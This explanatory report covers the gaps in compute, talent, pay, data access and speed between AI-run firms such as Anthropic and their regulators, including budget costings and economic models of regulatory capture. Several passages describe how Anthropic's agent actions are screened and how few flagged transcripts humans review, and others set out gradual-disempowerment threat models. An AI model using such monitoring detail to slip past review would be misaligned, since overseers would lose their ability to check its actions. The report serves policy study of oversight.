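# Capability and Resource Gaps Between AI-Run Firms and Their Overseers

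## What separates AI-run firms from their overseers

An AI-run firm is an organisation in which AI systems carry out a large share of operations or decisions, with people directing and reviewing. Its overseers are the regulators, courts and auditors that check it from outside. Such a firm usually has more computing power, better-paid experts, fuller records of its own conduct and faster operations than its overseers. Businesses have always known things relevant to oversight that their overseers do not, which economists call information asymmetry. AI tends to widen this gap because a firm can add machine labour as fast as it can pay for it, while a public body needs a budget and months of recruitment to add one inspector.

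### How far the laboratories have gone

People still direct every leading AI company, but the companies that build the most capable models have handed much of their daily work to those models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures. Its report *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input.) *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) cites the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which says that the share had passed 90% by September and that each engineer was contributing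 more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Favaro and Clark estimated that code per engineer had increased eightfold in the second quarter of 2026, and thought even that almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the jump from eight to 45 may come from a difference in what was counted, as Anthropic's prospectus does not specify what counts as a contribution. The 80% figure also depends on what is counted. It covers only lines merged into production, whereas company leaders who included scripts and experimental code had already put the share at 90% or more. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, coding agents alone more than double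 that output in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Anthropic introduced an index for its research as a whole in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90% of it, but worked fully autonomously on none, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. In February, Claude had led less than 1%. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded them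 on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. The grader therefore belongs to the same model family as the AI whose work it graded, and outsiders have so far had to take the result largely on trust.

According to KSL, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees build tools to watch the agents instead.

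This activity has sped up model improvement by much less than the code figures suggest. METR examined Anthropic from inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. An overseer who judged a firm by its code output would therefore overestimate how much faster its models were improving. Headcount is also a poor guide. Anthropic expects 100-person companies increasingly to do the work of 1,000-person ones because each employee will direct many agents.

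### Regulators, courts and auditors

A regulator is a public body that enforces rules on an industry. Depending on its legal powers, it can demand documents from a firm, order the firm to change or stop a practice, and fine it. A court acts only when somebody brings a case. It can then compel the parties to hand over evidence, forbid conduct, award damages, and strike down a regulator's decision. An auditor checks a firm's records or systems against a standard and gives an opinion on them. Auditors can't give orders, but they have leverage over a firm that needs a clean opinion because they can withhold it.

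The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. These models can be used for many tasks and include those behind chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to investigate the models' providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

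The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. It has no regulatory powers, so it can report a dangerous result but cannot make a company act on it.

CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was previously called the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI. It too evaluates models and is not a regulator.

### Five gaps

An overseer without enough compute, the computing power used to train, run or test AI models, has to take a company's test results on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion in compute commitments in the company's prospectus, with $131 billion in hand. No testing institute buys on that scale. Testing a model takes far less compute than building one, so an overseer does not need to match that sum, but it does need enough to repeat the most important tests.

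The talent gap is a shortage of people who understand the systems. For example, a town's only planning officer might be a lawyer by training who has to review bridge drawings from a team of structural engineers. The pay gap is the difference in what the two sides can offer such people. A tax office might train an accountant for three years, only for a large accountancy firm to offer them twice the salary. The two gaps overlap, but better pay would not close the talent gap by itself, because some skills are scarce at any salary. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable models, and a regulator that wants to know how such a model was developed is looking for staff in or near that group.

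The data access gap exists because the firm holds records that the overseer never sees. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that empirical evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The companies accept part of this diagnosis, though they still choose what to disclose. Anthropic presents its measurements as a response to the public's inability to see inside the laboratories, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly argues for showing how the most capable systems develop.

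The speed gap is the difference between how fast a firm acts and how fast anyone outside can review what it did. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Software screened each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system checks the record afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, IT之家 reported, passing the 50 or so of highest priority to human reviewers. People therefore review about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and these reviewers work for the firm and have full access to its systems.

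The gaps also make one another worse. A regulator without experts might ask a company for its safety tests and receive thousands of accurate pages, when it should have asked for the flagged transcripts that no person had read. An expert would know to ask for those, but would have nothing to test without access to the data. If the company does provide the transcripts, 100,000 a week are too many for a small team to read, so the regulator needs compute to sort them. By the time it finishes, the company may have replaced the model. The official who learnt how to frame the request also becomes a much more attractive hire for the companies that receive such requests.

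METR's visit to Anthropic is a useful test of oversight by skilled evaluators with unusually good access. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. This is a real safeguard because readers know roughly where evidence is missing, but they still cannot check the reasoning. Even with access, the evaluators were left with open questions, because much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible readings and researchers at both organizations were unsure how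 to put it together.

### Capacity, authority and will

An overseer needs capacity (people, money and tools), authority (legal power) and will (readiness to use that power). Fixing one does not supply the others, and much muddled advice on equipping overseers comes from treating them as one thing. METR had capacity at Anthropic, but it could see and publish things only by agreement. AISI can be excellent at testing and still be unable to order a recall. A court has ample authority over the parties before it but may have no staff who can read a training log.

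The AI Office faced problems of authority, capacity and will within one summer. Its new powers took effect on a fixed date, 2 August 2026, but it was short of staff to use them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission's request for 38 more posts had to wait for the 2027 EU budget. In an open letter, researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission's leaders to use the new powers with "confidence and resolve". They had reason to wonder whether the Commission would do so, because the US president had just threatened the EU with "a very big price" over a fine on Google under a different law, and the Commission was describing its own plan as constructive dialogue with providers. Extra staff would help the AI Office investigate more models but would not reduce the political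 risk of imposing a fine.

Touzet advised assigning the limited staff to the few providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. That is sensible for a small office, but it leaves the larger group of AI-run firms that only use such models for someone else to oversee.

### Why the gap matters, and the case that it does not

Any of these shortfalls can let a particular breach go unpunished. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a larger loss is possible, in which people lose their influence over economies, cultures and states step by step, without any AI system seizing power.

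The argument starts from two reasons that institutions serve people. People control them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting, and choosing what to buy. Firms and states have also needed human labour and thought, so they have had to keep people able and willing to provide them. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need fades, which also weakens deliberate control. A strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens.

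Kulveit and colleagues do not expect firms to keep strict human oversight voluntarily, because a company that did would fall behind one that gave it up. They add that the wage rules, safety standards and taxes that apply to human labour mostly do not apply to AI labour. The companies that gain can then use their money to shape policy, which makes further steps in the same direction easier.

Inspectors have long relied on a firm's employees, who sign the records, answer questions under oath, refuse improper orders and sometimes report them. As AI agents take over the work, fewer people inside the firm know what it did, and fewer could block an improper order by refusing it.

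Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks the narrower question of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development, should they want to. Barnett grades each route by how hard it would be to undo. Company influence over policy and weak enforcement count as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If that grading is right, overseers should build up their capabilities early, while governments can still repair the failures.

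This is a forecast, and its central trend does not yet appear in the broadest statistics. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Some critics also doubt the mechanism that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while human power declines. The first part of that assumption has held up well so far, but the second is disputed and depends partly on how well overseers do their work.

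A more practical objection is that regulators have always known less than industry and have often coped. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has never understood a new compound as well as the company that developed it. But since 1962, American law has required the company to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works before selling it. The agency only has to judge that evidence, not discover the drug's effects itself, and it can refuse approval. The agency's ignorance becomes the company's problem, because the drug stays off the market until the company settles the agency's doubts.

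Aviation regulators rely on manufacturers even more heavily. Airline travel became extremely safe under that arrangement, but the arrangement has also failed badly. The US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand flight-control software that later played a central part in two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

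So a less-informed overseer can do well, but the drug example depends on conditions that AI-run firms do not automatically meet. A drug company has to prove its case before it sells, and patients take the same pill that was tested in the trial. Neither EU nor US law requires a regulator's approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. An AI-run firm can also swap the model behind thousands of agents between inspections, and then the evidence from the earlier inspection describes a system the firm no longer uses.

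## Measuring the gap and costing an adequate overseer

The AI Act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement but gives no number and leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure, according to the legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. For CAISI, the law gives even less guidance, because Congress had not written its duties into law by July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Anyone judging whether such an office is large enough has to estimate the resources its work requires and compare them with what it has.

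A firm's total spending is a poor measure of what its overseer needs. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At that rate, the two items come to about $24 billion a year. CAISSI receives $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so the ratio is about 2,400 to 1. That ratio would rise steeply if Anthropic's sales doubled, even though the company's newest model would be no harder to test.

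The spending figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus. A company is liable for false statements in such a filing, so it is a better source than a blog post, although, according to its cover, no regulator has vouched for its accuracy.

Comparisons with other public spending can mislead too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, costed an expanded CAISSI in spring 2026. It observed that the full version, at $84 million a year, would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter jet, and that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to AISI. These comparisons bear on whether the US can afford the spending and how high a political priority it is, but not on whether the budget is adequate, because the number of models that need testing does not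 grow with the size of the federal government.

### Staff per provider

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, but most of them did not investigate companies. The European Commission's description of the workforce includes administrative assistants, and the office must also promote AI innovation. According to Soares, 34 people worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported a parliamentary reply that put the safety unit at more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

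An investigation needs engineers who can test a model and lawyers who can draft a decision that survives an appeal. A generous count of enforcement staff therefore includes both the compliance and safety teams, 72 people in total, while a strict count includes only the 34 in compliance. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, put the office at about 85 people, with some 30 assigned to implementing the Act. Total staff has since grown by 70%. Enforcement staff has more than doubled by the generous count but hardly changed by the strict one.

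Soares names eight large companies in connection with the Code of Practice, a voluntary framework for showing compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed one chapter, and Meta refused. For those eight alone, the AI Office has nine staff per provider on the generous count and just over four on the strict one. The true ratios are lower, since the office will also monitor DeepSeek and newer companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. The 38 posts that Fortune described as an expansion already under way do not belong in a count of current staff, because they still depended on the 2027 budget.

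Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Few of them work on anything the AI Office will examine, so comparing nine officials with all 5,300 employees overstates the gap. A fairer comparison would count only the staff who test the company's models and prepare its regulatory documents, and an overseer can ask for that number.

Headcount also leaves out the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. In mid-August, OpenAI had reported 3.1 agent workdays per human workday across its whole research organisation. Running time doesn't measure useful output, so it would be wrong to count each agent as another employee.

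### Budgets, and why the UK-US ratio is both six and eight

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute's funding was almost six times CAISSI's, while ABC News reported in November that the institute's budget was about eight times CAISSI's.

The difference comes from a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISSI for the 2026 financial year. CAISSI also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government computing projects. Adding half of the loan gives $15 million for the year. At $1.35 to the pound, the rate Transformer used in a 2025 article, £66 million is about $89 million. That is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million, so "one-eighth" slightly overstates CAISSI's relative funding. The lower ratio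 is better for judging what CAISSI could do in 2026, but it includes money that CAISSI can't count on once the loan runs out, so the higher ratio is better for later years.

There are also proposals for larger sums. The president's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for CAISSI, one bill would raise its funding to $20 million, and a draft of another would authorise $100 million. CAISSI has not received any of this money, and even if Congress authorises spending, it has to appropriate the money separately.

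Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the £100 million with which AISI began to the AI Office's €46.5 million, but the first figure is a founding sum and the second is a yearly budget. AISI's £66 million budget also leaves out its priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Ignoring that access understates AISI's resources, but adding the facilities' full value to the budget would overstate them just as badly, because that value covers entire national programmes and AISI uses only part of them.

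| Organisation | People | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 145 in July 2026, of whom 34 in compliance and 38 in safety; 38 more posts proposed | €46.5m, reported in 2025 | Soares; Transformer |
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66m a year, plus access to public supercomputers | AI Security Institute |
| CAISSI | Less than a third of AISI's total staff | $10m a year, or $15m with the loan | ABC News; Transformer |
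| Anthropic | About 5,300 employees in September 2026 | In the first half of 2026, $3.152bn on personnel and $8.945bn on compute and infrastructure | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI, research staff only | 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day | $2,400 of agent use a day for the median researcher, at list prices | The Rundown AI |

Comparing what overseers find is a useful check on comparisons of their budgets. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found. That fits the difference in funding, but it doesn't prove that funding was the cause, because companies choose which findings to credit and the Trump administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments in June.

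### Pay, records and speed

Anthropic's personnel costs come to about $1.2 million a year per employee, based on doubling its half-year bill and dividing by its 5,300 employees. The true figure is higher, because the company had fewer employees in the first half of the year. IFP allows about $350,000 for each CAISSI employee, including overheads. Much of the difference is stock, which a public body cannot offer. Anthropic attributed a $1.9 billion rise in stock-based pay and a $510 million rise in cash pay to its growing workforce.

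Pay varies widely around the average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts it at roughly $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher and more than $30 million for the most sought-after people at the laboratories. An overseer should compare its offer with what a laboratory pays for the same job. It may be able to afford good test engineers even if it can never afford the most sought-after researchers.

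The share of records relevant to a case that the overseer can open without the firm's consent is a more direct measure of access than money, which is a weak one. To measure speed, the overseer can compare the time from a model's release to its own finished assessment with the time from release until the firm replaces the model.

### What $84 million would buy

IFP estimated the staff needed for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, after speaking to members of evaluation organisations and comparing its numbers with staffing at bodies such as AISI. In the full version, building evaluations and standards costs $24.6 million a year, and running the evaluations and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million. Sharing findings and working with industry and foreign governments costs $10.2 million, and bringing in research expertise costs $3.5 million. These total $52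 million. The rest of the budget covers leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and compute.

The salary in the model is $195,200, the top step of GS-15, which is the highest grade on the general federal pay scale. IFP multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, giving about $350,000 a person. The multiplier comes from the accounts of CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. IFP applies the same rate to everybody and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior engineers.

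IFP then adds 10% to the personnel bill for other overheads. Call the result the base, B. Contractors cost another 10% of B and compute 8%, so:

total = B + 0.10B + 0.08B = 1.18B

With a total of $84 million, B is about $71.2 million and compute about $5.7 million. Removing the 10% overhead included in B leaves $64.7 million for personnel, enough for about 185 people at $350,000 each. The limited version costs $26 million, which by the same steps covers about 57 people and $1.8 million of compute. It could run basic evaluations of new models and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other governments. The 2027 budget request would pay for roughly this version.

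The full version costs nearly the same as AISI, but this gives only limited support for the estimate, partly because IFP used AISI's staffing as a benchmark. The estimate is also for a testing centre, and a regulator doing the same technical work would also need investigators and litigators.

IFP also assumes that a set of evaluations can run for many years before it needs major changes, which frees engineers for other work. That seems optimistic for tests of capability, because a test that every new model passes no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. Running the tests is also laborious. IFP itself explains that evaluators must try many set-ups to find a model's best performance and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether a result is genuine.

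### The compute line

The $5.7 million for compute is now the most outdated part of the estimate. Spread over 185 people and 250 working days, it comes to about $123 per person per day. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026. Over 250 days that is $600,000, so CAISSI's entire compute budget would cover about ten such researchers.

The allowance looked ample when IFP was preparing it. The investor Tunguz puts the OpenAI median in late March at only $14 a day. Emberson describes the growth since then in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

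| Date in 2026 | Median use per OpenAI researcher per day | Cost over 250 days | Researchers that $5.7m would equip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | $3,500 | About 1,600 |
| Mid-August | $600 | $150,000 | 38 |
| October | $2,400 | $600,000 | 9.5 |

These sums use API list prices, the prices outside customers pay to run a model through the developer's interface. OpenAI runs its own models, so its actual cost per researcher is presumably less than $600,000. List prices are closer to an overseer's actual costs, because an overseer has to buy access unless it negotiates a discount or the developer provides free access for testing. Free access would make $5.7 million go much further, but the overseer would then depend on access granted by the company it is testing.

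In its September report, OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff in the research organisation as researchers. Use varies widely within that group. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day in August, and $5.7 million would equip about three people at that level. These figures cover only agents and exclude the compute for training experiments. CAISSI's evaluators do a different job and don't need to match these numbers, but they do need to run agents through long tasks many times, and they could do little of that at $123 a day.

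A budget holder could move money from salaries to compute. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. A 40% cut to the staff in IFP's full version would leave 111 people and, with the savings spent on compute, raise the compute budget to about $34 million, or $1,230 per person per day. That is still only half the OpenAI median. The respondents work for a company that sells agents and gave nothing up by answering, so 40% is no guide to the right cut. An overseer also needs people for work that it should not delegate, such as questioning a company's engineers. Still, a compute share of 8% now looks too low for a body whose main task is testing models.

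### How many staff the AI Office needs

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Eight think tanks later asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) contrasts that number with the current team of 36. Transformer used the same number in 2025 for the AI Office's total staff, not just its supervisors of general-purpose models, and thought even that might be too few.

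Reaching 160 in four years requires growth of about 45% a year from 36, or 22% a year from the generous count of 72. Either rate is feasible if the office gets the money and can recruit, though recruiting is a serious problem in itself.

Whether 160 officials would be enough depends mostly on how many models they must review. If each official works 44 weeks a year and eight providers each release six models a year that need a review, today's 36 officials could spend 33 staff-weeks on each model, and 160 could spend 147. If by 2030 there are 20 such providers and each releases 12 models a year, the 160 would have 29 staff-weeks per model, slightly less than the 36 have in the first case. These release numbers are illustrative, but a fivefold rise in releases would cancel the entire increase in staff. Better software for the officials would reduce the staff time each model needs, as would a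 rule that most updates need only a light check.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU was negotiating in May 2026, would also expand the AI Office's job. It would give the office sole authority over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over AI built into very large online platforms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the office planned to hire 53 people for its additional duties, including a supervised testing scheme for companies. If Pour Demain's figure of 160 excludes that work, the combined requirement is 213. In 2024, Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had already called for more than 200 people to be in place within a year to implement the Act.

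AI Founders expects systematic enforcement to become possible once the team reaches even 80 people, half of 160. The 38 proposed posts would expand the team from 36 to 74 people, close to that threshold. But AI Founders does not estimate the workload, so its threshold is a guess. A team of 160 is a reasonable recruitment target as long as the Commission revises it each year as it learns how long a review takes and how many models arrive.

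### Checking a claim that an overseer has enough

- Does the staff count cover only people now in post who test models or run investigations?
- How many providers and model releases does each of them handle in a year, and would the office cope if that number doubled?
- Is the money a yearly appropriation, or does it include loans, founding grants and bills that have not passed?
- How much compute does each evaluator have per working day, at the price the overseer really pays, and how old is the estimate?
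- Which important tests could the overseer repeat if the firm withdrew free access?
- Did somebody derive the budget from the work to be done, or copy it from a similar body that may itself be too small?
- What did the overseer finish last year, and were the models still in use when it did?

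## What a less-informed regulator can achieve

No realistic budget would let a regulator know as much about an AI-run firm as the firm knows about itself. Economists have worked out what such a regulator can still achieve, mostly for power, telephone and other monopolies. It can achieve a good deal, but the public pays more or gets weaker rules than it would if the regulator knew as much as the firm.

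### Information rent

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) considers a regulator who must set a monopoly's price and subsidy without knowing its costs. The regulator can ask the firm, but a firm with low costs gains by claiming that they are high. The paper's solution ties the price and subsidy to the cost the firm reports, so that the firm gains nothing by lying. A low-cost firm must therefore earn at least as much by telling the truth as it could by claiming high costs. The extra profit it keeps as a result is its information rent.

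Suppose a regulator wants an AI developer to install a safeguard that costs the developer either $2 million or $6 million. The two costs are equally likely, and only the developer knows which is true. To get the safeguard in every case, the regulator has to pay $6 million. A high-cost developer then breaks even, and a low-cost one keeps a rent of $4 million. The expected loss to the public is therefore ½ × $4 million = $2 million.

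The regulator could instead pay only 2. Low-cost developers would then install the safeguard and earn no rent, but high-cost developers would leave the market. If the safeguard is worth V to the public, paying 6 yields V − 6 and paying 2 yields ½(V − 2), so paying 6 is better whenever V is above 10. The rent is therefore probably worth paying for a safeguard against serious harm.

AI regulators rarely pay the developers they regulate. They usually offer a later deadline, an exemption or a weaker requirement instead, and a developer can gain from exaggerating its costs to get one of these, much as it could if the regulator offered payments. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) reworked the 1982 problem for a regulator that cannot make payments. They found conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy, and others under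 which the best policy excludes the firms with the highest costs.

Now suppose the regulator hires an inspector who uncovers the true cost half the time. A low-cost developer keeps its 4 only if the inspector fails, so the expected loss falls to ½ × ½ × 4 = 1. The inspector saves the public 1 per developer, so an inspection is worth at most 1. A budget holder can value an inspectorate by the losses it prevents, as a check on IFP's method of adding up the inspectorate's tasks. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) derives a similar policy, in which the regulator audits firms that report high costs and orders a refund if the audit shows that their costs were lower.

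### Hidden effort and hidden quality

A developer can also reduce the cost of a safeguard by putting in more effort. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added this possibility in a 1986 model, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains. The regulator sees the final cost but cannot tell whether a low cost is due to the firm's effort or to an easy job. Reimbursing whatever the firm spends eliminates rents but also removes its incentive to economise. A fixed payment preserves that incentive in full but leaves an efficient firm with a large rent.

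Their solution is a menu of contracts. The firm announces an expected cost Ĉ, does the work at an actual cost C, and receives

payment = a + b(C − Ĉ)

where a is a lump sum and b is the share of any overrun that the regulator covers. Both depend on the announcement. The most efficient firm chooses a contract with b = 0, which is a fixed price. Less efficient firms choose contracts with b between 0 and 1, and so have less reason to save. The regulator accepts this waste because it makes posing as an inefficient firm less attractive. High compliance costs are therefore not proof of a badly designed rule. The menu can also be simple. In one version of the model, a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement achieves at least three-quarters of what the ideal menu does.

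Fixed prices are riskier when the regulator cannot check quality. The firm can then save money by doing worse work, and its customers may find out only after buying the product. Much of AI safety has this problem. A developer with a fixed allowance has a reason to install the cheapest safeguard that passes the test, so leaving the developer to find its own savings is safer when the test is better.

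Firms are also less candid when they are regulated repeatedly. Suppose the developer has to replace its safeguard next year at the same cost. If it admits to a cost of 2 this year, next year's allowance will be 2. It could earn 4 each year by posing as high-cost, so the regulator would have to pay it 10 this year (its cost of 2 plus the 8 it gives up) to get the truth. But a high-cost developer could then claim to be low-cost, take the 10, spend 6 and quit with a profit of 4. Economists call the underlying problem the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole proved that, when costs can take any value within a range, no series of short-term contracts gets every firm to reveal its costs at the start.

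A regulator can weaken the ratchet effect by promising not to change a rule for several years. This approach suits long-lived assets such as water mains better than AI models, which developers replace within months.

### Why better inspectors are worth capturing

A low-cost developer would give up to 4 to keep the inspector quiet, while a high-cost developer would give nothing, because it loses nothing if the inspector reports the truth. This incentive is the starting point for theories of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of the industry it regulates over the public's.

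The best-known of these theories comes from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, seeking subsidies, barriers against new rivals, restrictions on substitute products and help in fixing prices. The few firms that gain have a lot at stake and can organise easily, while the cost is spread thinly over everybody else. Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost $5 billion a year or more, which was about $25 for each American and hardly enough to make anyone campaign against them.

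Stigler's main statistical evidence came from truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to limit competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with trains. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks could not easily take over, and where roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results fit a contest between interest groups, but the regulated industry was trucking, which the railways wanted to restrict. The link with road quality also fits the public-interest view, since heavy trucks damage poor roads.

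*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) combines regulatory capture with hidden information. Its model has a firm, an agency that sometimes learns the firm's true costs, and a legislature that depends on the agency's reports. The agency can hide evidence but can't invent it. Bribes can be money, but Laffont and Tirole thought that hopes of a later job, friendships and freedom from public criticism were more common.

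The legislature can outbid the firm by rewarding the inspector for reporting low costs. In the example, the inspector finds low costs in a quarter of cases. If the firm can pass favours to the inspector without loss, the reward must be 4, so it costs 1 on average and cancels out all that the inspection saved. If a favour worth 1 to the inspector costs the firm 2, because it has to be disguised or breaks the law, a reward of 2 is enough.

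| Arrangement | Expected rent | Expected reward | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Inspector immune to favours | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward needed, favours pass without loss | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward needed, favours lose half their value | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Rules on gifts and later employment therefore help make an inspector worth hiring. They matter more as inspectors get better at finding the truth. If the inspector always found it, low-cost developers would have twice as many damaging findings to suppress. An overseer that spends heavily on technical skill but nothing on protecting its independence could lose much of the benefit of that skill.

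Another remedy is to reduce the stakes. In the model, the legislature shrinks firms' rents by accepting weaker incentives for them to save money, and it leaves the agency less discretion. Laffont and Tirole also found that opposing interest groups do not always cancel each other out. An environmental group that wants less production and a firm that wants to keep its rent may both prefer an uninformed legislature. Groups that want the truth to come out have little influence in the model, because the agency can only offer to withhold information. The model leaves out watchdogs that gather information themselves, which Laffont and Tirole acknowledged could improve matters. They also assumed that the legislature serves the public, which Stigler would not have accepted.

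### Capture without bribery

An honest agency can still end up seeing things as the industry does. Nolan McCarty's chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* examines this problem through the debate that followed the financial crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks, others to keep the structure of finance and give regulators more capacity to watch it. McCarty worries that in a very complex field an agency may have no good source of expertise apart from the firms it regulates. It must then choose between doing little and relying on what those firms tell it. Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise thinks special interests have the most influence when regulators need industry's help to understand an issue, and he recommends simpler rules.

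Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel showed in 2014 that a regulator's fear of embarrassment can have the same effect as a bribe. In their model, a bank argues against stricter regulation, and some of its arguments are too sophisticated for the regulator to follow. A regulator who worries about looking incompetent would rather accept such an argument than admit to not understanding it. The bank can therefore get its way even if it is wrong and nobody breaks a law. A regulator whose staff are secure enough to say "I don't follow this, show me the test" is much harder to capture in this way.

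Firms can weaken oversight as effectively by flooding a regulator with information as by withholding it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in a 2010 article on American administrative law. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they ignore an important one, so firms have little reason to be brief. Thirty submissions of 500 pages each would take 500 hours to read at two minutes a page. Smaller groups that can't keep up drop out, which leaves the agency with mostly industry's version of the facts. Firms can now have AI agents write such submissions, while officials remain responsible for the reply.

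### What experts see in AI policy

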